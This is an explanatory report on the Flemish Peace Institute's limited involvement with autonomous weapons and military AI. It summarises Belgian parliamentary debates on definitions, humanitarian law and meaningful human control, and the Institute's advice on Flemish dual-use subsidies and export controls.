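# The Flemish Peace Institute on autonomous weapons and military AI

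## What is the Flemish Peace Institute, and what has it published on autonomous weapons and military AI?

The Flemish Peace Institute (Vlaams Vredesinstituut in Dutch) is an independent research and advisory body at the parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking northern region of Belgium. The Flemish Parliament created it by decree in 2004 and houses it in the parliament's building in Brussels. In a brochure for members of parliament, the Institute calls itself a para-parliamentary institution, meaning that it works alongside parliament under its own board. Its tasks are research, advice and public information on peace and the prevention of violence. Director Nils Duquet leads a small team of five researchers (three of them permanent), a research assistant, a communications officer and an office manager. Besides weapons, the team studies polarisation in classrooms, violent radicalisation,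 drug-related shootings and Flemish foreign policy.

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets based on sensor data without further human intervention. Two Red Cross speakers gave nearly the same definition to the defence committee of the Belgian federal parliament in November 2021, which *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 8 juni 2006* (Ponthier, 2024) records. Military AI is a broader term that includes, for example, software that suggests targets to an officer who then decides.

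The Institute has written a great deal about who pays for weapons technology, who may export it and where it ends up, but it appears never to have devoted a report, an analysis or an advisory note to autonomous weapons or military AI. This is partly because its rules limit it to advising on what it has researched, and partly because the Belgian division of powers leaves most decisions about autonomous weapons outside Flemish control.

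### Reports and advisory notes

Researchers sign their reports, but advisory notes have no named author because their recommendations come from the Board of Directors, which bases them on the research. The notes therefore contain what the Institute recommends as a body.

The Board's membership gives them some political weight. According to *Friction*, the Flemish Peace Institute's annual report for 2025, political parties nominated six of the current members, and the Social and Economic Council of Flanders, where employers and trade unions meet, nominated four. Three come from the universities and three from the peace movement, and the Board co-opted two. Björn Rzoska chairs it, and Duquet is a member as director. A separate Scientific Council assesses the quality of the research. It consists of eight Belgian and foreign specialists, the Board's vice-chair and the director.

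On 15 June 2018 the Institute published an analysis and an advisory note on public support for military research and dual-use research, meaning research with both civilian and military applications. Diederik Cops, the Institute's researcher on export control, wrote the analysis, *Overheidssteun voor dual use en militaire O&O* (2018). In the note, *Advies over de actualisering van de IWT-richtlijn* (Vlaams Vredesinstituut, 2018), the Institute gave its view on updating the IWT guideline, the Flemish rule from 1994 against public funding for research that leads to applications in weapons. The Institute recalled that it had already advised on the guideline in 2007, with the unanimous agreement of its board, which includes both party nominees and peace activists.

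The Institute ties its advice strictly to its research, as a recent case unrelated to weapons shows. In February 2026 the federal defence committee asked for its opinion on a proposal to expand a secondary-school programme in defence and security, and the Board decided to take up the request. The resulting note, the Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Advies bij het voorstel van resolutie inzake de versterking en de uitbreiding* (2026), covers citizenship education and resilience, which the Institute had researched. It explicitly leaves out where in Flanders schools should offer the programme, how many teachers that would take, and which military skills pupils should learn, because the Institute had no research on those points. By the same standard, the Board would have little research to go on if asked whether Belgium should ban autonomous weapons, at least until a researcher had done the groundwork.

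Members of the Flemish Parliament can put questions to the Institute's director informally, but a full study requires a decision by the parliamentary committee that handles the subject. The Foreign Affairs Committee requested a 2025 report on Flemish cooperation with Ukraine this way. The decree also obliges the Institute to advise parliament every year on the Flemish Government's arms trade report, so each autumn it examines licences, buyers and end use. For instance, it has reviewed the government's restrictive line on exports to countries such as China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Israel (Vlaams Vredesinstituut, 2022), and its *Advies bij het jaarlijkse verslag van de Vlaamse regering* (2023) discussed the surge in defence spending after Russia invaded Ukraine.

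### Federal and Flemish powers

Suppose a company in Antwerp develops a drone that picks its own targets. A Flemish agency might subsidise the research, and the Flemish Government would decide whether the company may export the drone. The federal parliament decides whether Belgian law prohibits such a weapon. The federal Ministry of Defence decides whether to acquire it for the army, and federal diplomats speak for Belgium when states discuss a treaty.

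The clearest Flemish power is control over arms exports. Belgium transferred this power to its regions in 2003, and Flanders has had its own Arms Trade Decree since 2012. The Flemish Government gave its final approval on 8 May 2026 to a new draft decree that would replace it, according to *Ontwerp Vlaams Wapenhandeldecreet* (2026) by the research group International Peace Information Service (IPIS).

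Military research can receive both Flemish and federal money, but the larger sums are federal. Cops and Vandevoorde (2025), in *Evolutie, overheidssteun en internationalisering sinds 2021*, point out that a 2018 guideline already allowed Flemish funding for research with a military purpose. In the summer of 2025 the federal government announced more than €3 billion for military innovation between 2025 and 2033. The Flemish strategy of February 2026 sets aside more than €100 million for the coming years, plus a defence fund.

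Weapons bans and diplomacy are federal responsibilities in Belgium. The proposals to ban autonomous weapons would amend a federal weapons law, so they went to the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of the federal parliament.

The Institute describes its own expertise in much the same way. Its brochure for parliamentarians lists, by committee of the Flemish Parliament, policy questions that its researchers can help with. Under foreign policy, the questions concern arms exports to Israel, when civilian knowledge becomes strategic, and how to keep new technology out of the wrong hands. Under economy and innovation, they concern subsidies for military research. None of the questions is about autonomous weapons or military AI, though the one about new technology could lead to those subjects.

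The Institute also works on federal matters. In December 2021 it published a report on nuclear disarmament, a subject on which Flanders has no more say than it has on autonomous weapons. *Internationale nucleaire ontwapening en beleidsopties voor België en Vlaanderen* (Dewaegheneire, Vella and Paile-Calvo, 2021) sets out policy options for the federal and Flemish governments. Besides its request about the school programme, the federal defence committee asked the Institute for two notes that appeared in January 2025, one on teaching about the wartime resistance and one on cooperation between Belgium's governments in defence innovation.

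Ponthier (2025), in *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 8 juni 2006*, listed the five sources that gave the committee written advice on the most recent bill on weapons autonomy. They include the chief of defence and Human Rights Watch, but not the Institute. Nor does the Chambre des représentants list the Institute among the bodies that gave written opinions on a resolution about arming Belgian drones. The division of powers makes an Institute study of autonomous weapons less likely, but the nuclear report is good evidence that such a study is still possible.

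### What the Institute has issued

Searches in Dutch and English for work by the Institute on autonomous weapon systems, killer robots, artificial intelligence or drones found no dedicated publication between 2013 and late 2026. The evidence is strongest for 2025, because the annual report lists everything the Institute published that year: 15 reports, analyses and other publications, and five advisory notes. Ten of these 20 texts deal with weapons, the defence industry or dual-use goods, but none has autonomous weapons or military AI in its title. The word "autonomy" occurs once, in a report by John Pearson on innovation and dual-use, where it refers to "strategic autonomy", the European ambition to depend less on others. For 2013 to 2024 and the months after April 2026, the conclusion rests on the searches alone, not on a check of every title, so a short piece could have been missed.

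The Institute's closest public involvement with the subject is a panel discussion. On 23 and 24 March 2022, the Royal Higher Institute for Defence (RHID), a research institute of the Belgian defence ministry, held a colloquium in Brussels on the operational, ethical and legal aspects of autonomous weapons. The organisers wanted to clarify the terminology and offer an impartial debate, according to the event's web page, RHID's *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)* (2022).

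RHID's programme, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), gives a fair idea of who takes part in the Belgian discussion. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich opened by critically examining the argument from human control, and a researcher from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research reviewed how far the weapons had spread. In the afternoon, Sigurd Schelstraete of the federal foreign ministry spoke on the need for a new treaty and what it might contain. On the second day, most of the presentations came from military officers and manufacturers, including Northrop Grumman and the Belgian companies FN Herstal and John Cockerill Defence.

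Duquet was on the panel that closed the first day, a 90-minute discussion moderated by someone from the Flemish public broadcaster VRT. The programme also lists Georges Franchomme of FN Herstal, the philosopher Lode Lauwaert of KU Leuven, and Lode Dewaegheneire of the University of Liège, who had co-written the Institute's nuclear report a few months earlier. The RHID page doesn't include what the panellists argued. Duquet's place on the panel suggests that the organisers considered the Institute's views relevant, but we can't infer from it whether he favoured a ban. Even if he had clearly stated a position, it would have been his opinion as director, since the Board had adopted no advice on the matter.

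The other items touch on the subject more loosely. In order of date:

- September 2024: in its yearly arms trade advice, Vlaams Vredesinstituut (2024), the Institute raised the weapon systems that Russia uses in Ukraine. A press headline on the website of the Flemish Peace Institute has it warning that Flemish technology must not end up in Russian drones. The worry in the headline is about where technology goes, and it would apply to a remotely piloted drone as much as to one that chooses its own targets.
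- January 2025: in the Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Advies over de uitdagingen voor het dualusebeleid* (2025) the Board described how civilian companies and research institutions are becoming entangled with the military sector. Pearson's report came out with it on 3 February. Of everything the Institute has written, this work probably bears most directly on military AI, since so much of the underlying technology is civilian in origin.
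- September 2025: the Institute published the official Dutch summary of the *SIPRI Yearbook 2025*, a reference work on armament and security from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. SIPRI is responsible for the analysis. Anything in the summary about military AI is therefore SIPRI's finding, which the Institute has made available to Dutch-speaking readers.
- November 2025: Cops took part in a round table in Düsseldorf on the development of unmanned aircraft systems, in other words drones, and on arms control treaties as an answer to the threat. The verification centre of the German armed forces organised it. Like the 2022 panel, this was a staff member's appearance.
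- March 2026: in the note on the school programme, AI turns up in half a sentence. The Institute names the possible negative effects of digitalisation and AI among the risks facing society, along with extremism, geopolitical crises and climate change. It does not mention weapons that use AI.

In 2023, the Institute and the technology company Textgain launched an AI-powered gun violence monitor, a research tool that tracks shootings and is unrelated to military AI.

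The Institute is also linked to research on military AI through Marijn Hoijtink, a professor of international relations at the University of Antwerp who joined its Scientific Council in 2025. Utrecht University's *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?* reports that she and Lauren Gould have won a grant from the Flemish Research Foundation to investigate the use of AI in armed conflict. The project is not the Institute's, but the Council's duties include advising the Board on important trends in peace and security, so the Institute now has access to a specialist in the field.

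It is hard to tell whether the Institute will use her knowledge for a study of its own. The guiding idea of its new strategic plan is "resilient peace", meaning a stronger capacity in society to handle conflict, from schools and neighbourhoods up to diplomacy and defence. The work it has announced includes research on youth violence and on Flemish policy towards Israel and Palestine. Cops also expects the Institute to follow the economic and social effects of the new defence investments, which he says will be a serious challenge in the coming years.

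## How are autonomous weapons defined, and what are the legal and ethical arguments about them?

Searches found no definition of autonomous weapons by the Institute and no statement by its staff on the law or ethics of using them. Belgian lawmakers heard the legal and ethical arguments from others, mainly at two hearings of the Chamber's defence committee. *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van "killer robots" en gewapende drones* (Vandenput and Thiery, 2018) records the hearing of 6 December 2017, and *Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Ponthier, 2024) records the hearing of 10 November 2021. The speakers came from the defence ministry, the arms industry, the Red Cross, campaign groups and universities, but not from the Institute.

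### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Naessens (2025) points out in *Les armes autonomes et les défis de leur régulation* that states still have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The definition would determine which weapons a ban covers, and a broad definition could include weapons that Belgium already has.

Frédéric Casier and Laura De Grève, who spoke in 2021 for the French-speaking and Flemish branches of the Belgian Red Cross, defined an autonomous weapon as any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Such a weapon fires at whatever fits a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or know in advance, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. A weapon that only navigates by itself does not meet this definition.

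Daan Kayser of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, speaking for the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, defined autonomous weapons by what happens after activation, when they can attack without anyone's approval because sensor data trigger the force. In practice his definition covers the same weapons as the Red Cross's, which he said had broad international support.

Benoit Hellings, a Green MP who co-wrote the proposal for a ban that the committee discussed in 2017 and 2018, defined fully autonomous lethal weapons more narrowly. In July 2018 he described such a weapon as a device for injuring or killing that decides to act on the basis of an algorithm and learns by itself. He seems to have added the learning requirement himself. Two speakers at the 2017 hearing understood the proposal's criterion to be whether a machine selects its targets without human intervention.

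The three definitions sort familiar weapons differently:

| Weapon | Red Cross: autonomy in selecting and attacking | Kayser: sensor data trigger force after activation | Hellings: acts on an algorithm and learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Yes | Yes | Only if it learns |
| Loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target | Yes, in autonomous mode | Yes, in autonomous mode | Only if it learns |
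| Remotely piloted armed drone | No | No | No |

Casier and De Grève did not regard autonomous weapons as a separate class of weapon. With a loitering munition, for example, an operator may pick the target or leave the same munition to strike any radar or vehicle that fits a target profile. Some remotely operated systems, such as sentry robots, can already find and track targets, and the two speakers warned that a software update would be enough to let them fire on their own.

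Georges Heeren, who represented the technology federation Agoria and its defence branch in 2017, thought a broad definition absurd. Belgian warships already carried missiles that could select their own targets, and such systems had existed for thirty years. Even a police dog trained to attack anyone out of uniform would count, he said, since the dog decides whom to bite once its handler lets go. Denis Jacqmin of GRIP, a Brussels research group on peace and security, thought a broad definition might ban existing systems that cause no trouble, while a very strict one might ban only machines that nobody will ever build. He cited the British army's definition as a strict one because it required a system that could understand its target's intentions.

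The Belgian defence ministry distinguished between autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. Major Dirk Naessens, who negotiated for Belgium in the United Nations talks in Geneva, told the 2021 hearing that a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without an operator's intervention or permanent control. It is *fully* autonomous only if its designers mean it to operate outside a responsible chain of human command. Belgium wanted to ban the fully autonomous kind, which according to Naessens did not exist and had no military appeal. In 2017 Nicolas Lange, from the ministry's legal directorate, had defined it even more narrowly, as a weapon that nobody could switch off or take over by remote control and that could redefine its own mission. A ban limited to such weapons would restrict the army very little and would not cover anything in the table.

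The speakers disagreed over whether autonomous weapons already exist, largely because of these definitions. Lange and Naessens said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. Several MPs pointed to drones in Libya, which may well have been autonomous by the Red Cross's definition.

Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, had the best answer to Heeren's dog. She proposed defining the field broadly, banning the unacceptable weapons within it and regulating the rest. A ship's missile defence could then fall under the definition without becoming illegal. AIV's *Autonome wapensystemen*, written by advisers to the Dutch government, likewise urged the government to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones under regulation. The advisers had not called for support for such a ban in 2015.

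### The rules of war and the case of a house

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general rules of international humanitarian law apply to them as to any other weapon. The Red Cross speakers were most concerned about these:

- **Distinction.** Armies may attack only combatants and military objectives. They must spare civilians and civilian property, as well as fighters who are wounded or have surrendered.
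- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions.** They must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military, or if the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

Suppose soldiers turn a family's house into a command post. The house becomes a lawful target because it contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. At two o'clock an enemy officer launches a loitering munition programmed to strike any building in the district that emits a command post's radio signals. Half an hour later the soldiers leave in a hurry, with a transmitter still running, and the family comes home. The house is a civilian home again. At three o'clock the munition picks up the signal and strikes the house.

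The officer had good grounds for attacking command posts in the district, but at two o'clock he could not know which house the munition would hit, when, or who would be inside. The rule most directly at risk is precautions, because it requires the attacker to keep checking between launch and strike. Casier and De Grève thought it impossible to program a machine to do this, particularly in changing surroundings. Without the check, the munition hits a civilian home, which the rule of distinction is meant to prevent. If two soldiers had stayed behind, the house would have remained a lawful target, but someone would still have had to weigh the family's lives against the advantage of the strike, and nobody did because the family was not there at launch.

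An artillery shell can hit the wrong people for the same reason, but it is in the air only briefly. Minor made the general point that users have less control over a weapon when it operates over a larger area or for a longer time.

People are harder to classify than houses, because a civilian may take part in the fighting and then stop, and a soldier may surrender in many ways. Jacqmin said that sentry robots on the border between the two Koreas could already recognise a surrendering soldier. But in 2017 he considered machines unable to judge proportionality, and thought that a fighter without a uniform would be very hard to identify.

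Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before using it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lange explained how Belgium does this. The manager of a weapons programme asks the head of the ministry's legal service for a review, and the head consults a commission of military and civilian staff. The chief of defence receives the commission's advice and can allow the weapon, refuse it or set conditions. If the weapon changes significantly, the commission can review it again.

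For Lange, this procedure was one reason why Belgium did not need a ban. It works well enough for a weapon that behaves the same way every time, but a weapon that continues to learn in the field may no longer behave like the one the commission examined. Jacqmin wanted designers to rule out such learning, and Minor gave self-learning weapons as an example of what a treaty should prohibit.

Lange and Naessens both thought existing law was sufficient. Naessens argued that if no human could intend or predict a weapon's effects, the ban on indiscriminate weapons would already cover it. Kris Verduyckt, the later bill's main author, wondered what the United Nations talks were for if the law had no gap. Naessens is persuasive about weapons whose effects are entirely unpredictable, but the existing rules do not specify how much uncertainty is too much when the user can partly predict the effects.

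A related disagreement concerns what it means to choose a target. Lange maintained that a human being will always designate the targets. The Red Cross speakers held that the user of an autonomous weapon designates only a target profile, as when the officer in the example chose a type of radio signal and the munition located the house.

### Dignity, responsibility and escalation

Kayser's first ethical objection was that a machine cannot understand life, rights or freedom, and that letting it target people on its own would take away their dignity. Minor called this "digital dehumanisation", in which the weapon reduces a person to an object for sensors to detect and a machine to kill. This objection would hold even if the machine never made a mistake.

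Ponthier, the committee's rapporteur and a member for Vlaams Belang, doubted that killing with conventional weapons was any more ethical. Artillery shells cannot recognize human dignity either. Casier and De Grève offered a possible answer, which is that the relevant comparison is between people who use a weapon on targets they have specifically chosen and people who use one on targets they have not. This explains why human choice matters, but it is unlikely to convince someone who believes that only the number of deaths counts.

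Responsibility is a more practical problem. The Red Cross speakers explained that war crimes require intent, which a machine does not have. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the manufacturer, the programmer or the operator intended a strike that none of them could predict. Naessens replied that the state and the commander always remain responsible, since a commander is supposed to know what his weapons do. But he also said that commanders are responsible for effects they can reasonably foresee. Guillaume Defossé, a Green MP, responded that a commander who does not fully understand the algorithm cannot foresee its effects.

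Ponthier thought that responsibility could always lie with whoever decided to deploy the weapon, and that leaders who break the laws of war rarely stand trial anyway. She has a point about enforcement, but weak enforcement is a poor reason to make prosecution harder. Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology at Delft, had warned in 2017 that naming a responsible person in advance does not guarantee that anyone can find the culprit in the chain of command afterwards.

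Kayser also feared that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war and set off an arms race that spread them widely, and that fighting could start by accident and escalate at machine speed. Ponthier thought the race was already under way and that Western democracies would only weaken themselves by staying out. Defossé recalled that Belgium had not reasoned that way about anti-personnel mines. The comparison is fair for weapons that target people, but less so for missile defence, which an army can hardly do without.

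### Faster defence and fewer mistakes

Jacqmin called autonomous defences almost indispensable in modern warfare because ships and armoured vehicles have to stop incoming missiles faster than a person can react. Kayser and Minor did not want to ban these defences. Their proposed bans covered weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, so a ship could still shoot down a missile. Neither wanted to rely on a legal distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Kayser said an army can quickly convert one into the other, and Naessens also found the two hard to distinguish.

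Heeren predicted that machines would eventually make fewer mistakes than soldiers. He said most victims die because of human error. He would test and certify each system and allow it if it made fewer errors than its operator, much as governments approve cars before they go on the road. Lange added that machines feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. If they were both right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, which makes this a serious argument against one.

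Maaike Verbruggen, a specialist in weapons technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, explained in 2021 why such testing is difficult. A machine-learning program learns associations from training data, so its developers do not know exactly how it reaches a conclusion. If they train it on footage from Afghanistan and Iraq, they cannot be sure it will work at the North Pole. Situations also arise in war that are not in any training data.

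She was just as worried about how soldiers and computers work together. By her account, American sailors shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 because they distrusted a computer that had correctly identified it as civilian. In the Gulf War, the crews of Patriot air defence systems trusted their computers too much and shot down friendly aircraft. The first case supports Heeren, since the mistake was human. Together, the two cases suggest that testing the machine alone would miss many important errors.

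Danny De Schreye, who had worked on AI at KU Leuven for 35 years, told the 2017 hearing that a weapon able to decide to kill must also be able to decide not to. He said this requires moral judgement, which depends on common sense and general knowledge of the world, and that researchers had no idea how to build these. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens this part of his argument. He also argued that AI solves problems differently from people. For example, a chess computer calculates millions of positions a second, while a world champion thinks three or four moves ahead. Even a very capable weapon might therefore make mistakes that no soldier would make. Santoni de Sio favoured a ban for the time being because the risks were too high, and noted that states could lift it if the technology improved.

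### What meaningful human control requires

Jacqmin distinguished three levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", the weapon acts only after a person has done something. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon acts alone.

Santoni de Sio thought that a person's presence is not enough for meaningful control. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was able to dismiss a computer's warning of a nuclear attack because he understood the system and saw that the warning did not look like a real attack. A Tesla driver who died after leaving the steering to the autopilot was also in the loop, but he trusted the car too much to be in control of it. Meaningful control therefore requires a person who understands the system, has reason to question it and is able to step in.

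The Red Cross speakers translated this into a combination of limits, and the example of the house illustrates what each would do:

- **Targets:** the user may attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks. The officer could not have set the munition to look for a house, which becomes military only through its use.
- **Duration and area:** a search of five minutes in one street leaves much less time for the soldiers to go and the family to return than an hour over a whole district. The Red Cross would also limit the scale of force.
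- **Situation:** the user may launch the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, which would exclude most towns.
- **Intervention:** a person supervises the weapon and can switch it off in time, for instance on seeing the family at the door.

None of this necessarily means that a person must approve every shot. A warship's crew could switch on its missile defence for a short time at sea, restrict it to incoming missiles and stay ready to turn it off. The crew would exercise control mostly through choices made beforehand. Kayser argued that armies could keep the military advantage of autonomy this way. Jacqmin observed in 2017 that armies made little use of the autonomous modes their missiles already had, apparently because they preferred to stay in control at every step.

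The limits also have drawbacks. Supervision needs a connection between the operator and the weapon, which Heeren pointed out an enemy can hack. He first said that a weapon without a connection could not be hacked, but later conceded that hackers could get into any system. Jacqmin wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of cities. Hellings objected that much of today's fighting takes place in cities, and that nobody could have defeated Islamic State without driving it out of them.

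The word "meaningful" also remains vague. Peter Buysrogge, an MP for the Flemish nationalist N-VA, asked in 2021 how a law could define it, and the Red Cross's list of limits contains no figures for time or distance. Naessens said that people should interact with a weapon from its design to its retirement, and that the amount of interaction should depend on where and how the army uses it. A commander could apply that standard, but a court would need a more definite one to decide whether an hour was too long for a weapon to operate over a district.

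## What does the Institute recommend on technology that can end up in weapons?

The Institute's advice concerns the Flemish rules on subsidies and exports, which help determine whether sensors, software and AI end up in weapons. Some of the texts giving this advice mention AI and drones as examples, but the recommendations are about technology in general. The Institute appears to have made no recommendation specifically on autonomous weapons or military AI.

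A hypothetical firm in Ghent makes an image-recognition module, a small camera and computer that count cars and lorries at junctions. A drone manufacturer wants the module for an attack drone, because software that can tell a lorry from a car can also be trained to recognise a military truck. The Flemish authorities could intervene when the firm applies for a subsidy, when it ships the module, or when they ask who will eventually use the drone.

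### Public money for military research

In 1994, a guideline from Minister-President Luc Van den Brande barred the Flemish innovation agency IWT from supporting research that led directly to weapons applications. Under that rule, the agency could have subsidised the firm in Ghent to develop a traffic counter, but not to fit the same module to an attack drone. In its unanimous advice of 2007, the Institute asked the government to respect the spirit of the guideline and extend it to every form of Flemish support.

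In early 2018 the technology federation Agoria called on the government to relax the guideline. The European Union was preparing a European Defence Fund, which would pay only 20% of the cost of developing military equipment, or 30% for some joint projects, and leave the rest to governments and companies. Flemish companies could take part, but without Flemish subsidies they would have to cover their share themselves. Agoria wanted them to compete on equal terms with companies elsewhere in Belgium and Europe. Peace organisations, trade unions and academics wanted the government to keep and strengthen the guideline.

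The president of the Flemish Parliament asked the Institute for new advice. The Board replied on 15 June 2018 with the Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Advies over de actualisering van de IWT-richtlijn en over het Vlaamse beleid* (2018). It found no conclusive reason to depart from its 2007 position, but it also set out serious arguments for change. None of the other European countries and regions in its study had a comparable rule, so the guideline could put Flemish companies at a disadvantage. But military projects would take money away from civilian innovation, and the economic benefits of the European fund were uncertain.

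Both sides could also appeal to the blurred boundary between civilian and military research. One could argue that the blurred boundary makes a ban on funding military research hard to apply, and the other that there is less reason to subsidise military research if civilian research already produces much of what armies need. The Board added that the boundary becomes clearer as a product nears completion. Nobody can say whether basic research on recognising shapes is military, but testing a shape-recognition module on an armed drone clearly is.

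Above all, the Board demanded a thorough public and parliamentary debate before any change to the guideline. If the government did decide to fund military research, the Vlaams Vredesinstituut wanted each project to fit Flemish policy on security, foreign affairs and arms exports, among other areas. It also asked for ethics committees at institutions that do basic research, and for individual researchers to have the right to refuse a project on ethical grounds. The recommendations don't mention AI or autonomy. Drones come up only among the equipment that the Belgian army was planning to buy.

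On 10 July 2018, less than four weeks after the advice, innovation minister Philippe Muyters submitted a replacement guideline (Cops and Vandevoorde, *Vlaamse defensiegerelateerde sector*, 2025). It allowed subsidies for research with a military purpose, except for certain products, mainly firearms, artillery and ammunition. Some projects also had to pass an ethical and strategic committee. Agoria got most of what it wanted, and the Institute got a check on projects. But the timetable left little room for the debate the Institute had called for.

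In November 2024 VARIO, the government's advisory council on innovation and enterprise, recommended scrapping the Muyters guideline. The Flemish Defence Plan of April 2025 did so. It removed the excluded product categories but kept the ethics check.

For the firm in Ghent, this means that a project to adapt the module for a drone became eligible in 2018. Until 2025, eligibility might still have depended on whether the drone counted as ammunition, as a loitering munition might. The ethics check is now the main safeguard, but if the firm received its subsidy for the traffic counter, the committee would probably never hear about the drone.

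### Technology that is not on a list

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation relies on a long list of goods and technologies. A Flemish company needs a licence from the Flemish Strategic Goods Control Unit to export a listed item outside the EU. In its advice of 21 January 2025, the Vlaams Vredesinstituut called this reliance on a formal list completely outdated.

One reason is that innovation now mostly moves from civilian companies to armies, whereas during the Cold War military inventions found civilian uses. The Institute's examples include AI, drones and robotics. It also notes that the Flemish Government promised in 2023 to support companies working on dual-use technology such as AI, cameras, sensors and drones. The firm in Ghent would fit that description well.

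Another reason is that Russia, Iran, North Korea and China have obtained Western components for drones and missiles, many of them commercial products that anyone could buy. A list of goods also does little to control knowledge, for example when a university works with a foreign partner that wants to use the results for weapons.

For the study behind the advice, the Institute asked representatives of Flemish government departments, companies, universities, research centres and civil society organisations about their experiences and needs. This is a good way to find out which rules people can work with, but it gives weaker evidence on whether those rules would keep technology from people who would misuse it.

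The Institute prefers companies and research institutions to do more of the checking themselves, with help from the government, which would remain responsible for export control. It considers a longer list neither the most feasible nor the most desirable option.

If the Ghent module is not on the list, the firm can normally export it without a licence. But the Dual-Use Regulation has a catch-all clause that lets the authorities require a licence for an unlisted product if they suspect it is meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This clause won't stop the sale if the drone manufacturer is in a country without an embargo. Even with an embargo, somebody has to suspect that the traffic counter is going into a drone, and the firm is more likely to notice this than a civil servant.

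The Vlaams Vredesinstituut therefore wants the government to explain clearly when the catch-all clause applies and to report how often it uses the clause. It also wants the government to define "specially designed or modified for military use", in line with other European countries, because the phrase determines which products fall under the Arms Trade Decree. A clear definition would help if the firm trains its software on pictures of tanks, because the module might well meet that definition. It would not help if the customer does the training after delivery, because the module was still a traffic counter when the firm exported it.

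The Institute asks the government to draw up a policy framework on strategic autonomy, peace and security. A discussion paper would come first, with input from industry, researchers and civil society, followed by a policy document for parliament to debate. Small companies and start-ups would get help setting up internal checks, and the authorities would share warning signs about suspicious customers. The Institute also wants administrative fines or other sanctions for some export violations, which would be faster than criminal prosecution. It says universities should strengthen their ethics committees and teach students and researchers how others could misuse their work. In its view, basic research could be exempt from export control, as long as an ethics committee looks at possible misuse and at foreign partnerships.

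Some participants in the study worried that the government was passing more and more responsibility on to them, but Cops writes in the Institute's annual report that companies and research institutions are willing to accept it. The government had already promised a Flemish contact point for knowledge security in its coalition agreement, so the Institute was partly asking the government to carry out its own plans. The broader framework seems to have been harder to get, as Duquet wrote in the same annual report that a comprehensive government policy for companies and research institutions was still more necessary than ever.

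### The Flemish Defence Plan

Besides ending the Muyters guideline, the Defence Plan promised new funding. The Flemish innovation agency would have €10 million for military research in 2025, rising to as much as €50 million in 2029. A defence fund could grow to €1 billion, with slightly more than half coming from private investors. The plan also called on two public investment companies, PMV and LRM, to support the sector.

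The Institute had organised a conference on these choices in the Flemish Parliament on 20 March 2025, with a panel that included Agoria and the peace organisation Pax Christi. It then adopted an advisory note on the plan. The note reflects that day's debates and, according to the Institute's annual report, strongly advocates new investment in diplomacy and international cooperation. The Institute does not oppose rearmament as such. In his foreword to the annual report, Duquet writes that Europe needs to expand its defence capabilities and that peace without a proper defence force is a utopia.

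He does see risks in Flanders' approach. The plan gives defence projects faster procedures and more flexible criteria, which could tempt companies and researchers to look for a military link they would not otherwise have sought. The Ghent firm might mention drones in its application just to get a quicker decision. Duquet also points out that PMV and LRM have little experience with defence. He wants them to assess projects for research security, export control and foreign policy, and to be open about what they support. He made these comments as director, but they are close to the Board's advice of January 2025, which asked for transparency and for protection of the civilian research budget.

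Flemish companies and research institutions have not had much trouble finding military research money elsewhere. Cops and Vandevoorde counted the participants in projects under the European Defence Fund and DEFRA, the Belgian defence ministry's research programme:

| | Flanders | Brussels | Wallonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFRA projects with a participant from the region, 2021–2024 (27 in total) | 19 | 18 | 10 |
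| European Defence Fund projects with a participant from the region, 2021–2023 | 31 | 29 | 22 |
| Money received from the European Defence Fund, 2021–2023 | €47 million | €22.4 million | €28.1 million |

Flemish organisations took part in about a fifth of all European Defence Fund projects and received about 1.5% of the money. Most of the 29 Flemish participants in DEFRA were new to defence. KU Leuven took part in five projects and the chip research centre imec in four. The two researchers conclude that the fear of Flemish companies being shut out of European partnerships seems unfounded. This doesn't prove that Agoria was wrong in 2018, because all these projects started after the government relaxed the guideline.

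Direct Flemish support was much smaller. Four companies received a total of €2 million for mainly military projects in 2023 and 2024. Another €4.7 million went to 22 recipients for dual-use projects between 2022 and 2024. These sums are smaller than one might expect if Flemish subsidies were essential for taking part in European projects. The analysis does not discuss AI, and the only drones it mentions are underwater ones for the Belgian and Dutch navies.

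### What companies should check themselves

In January 2025 the Institute also published a report on human rights due diligence in the defence sector. Due diligence means that a company investigates whether its business could contribute to human rights violations and takes steps to prevent this. The company also considers whether it should deliver a product even when the government would allow it under export control rules.

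Cops explains in the Flemish Peace Institute's annual report why this is difficult for arms companies. The greatest risks with weapons arise after the sale, when somebody uses them, whereas in many industries the worst abuses happen during production, for example in a mine. Supply chains are also opaque. Audits and digital tracking already have their limits in the diamond trade and are not guaranteed to work for weapons. Governments have to help because they are often both the only customer and the regulator.

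The firm in Ghent would have to ask the drone manufacturer which armies buy its drones and how they use them. The manufacturer might refuse to answer, or might not know yet. A supplier of one small component has little power to insist, though it could still decline the order. For an autonomous drone, the firm would also need to know how reliably its module recognises targets in battle, and nobody would have tested that for a traffic counter. The Institute's summary of the report does not discuss this or mention AI or drones.

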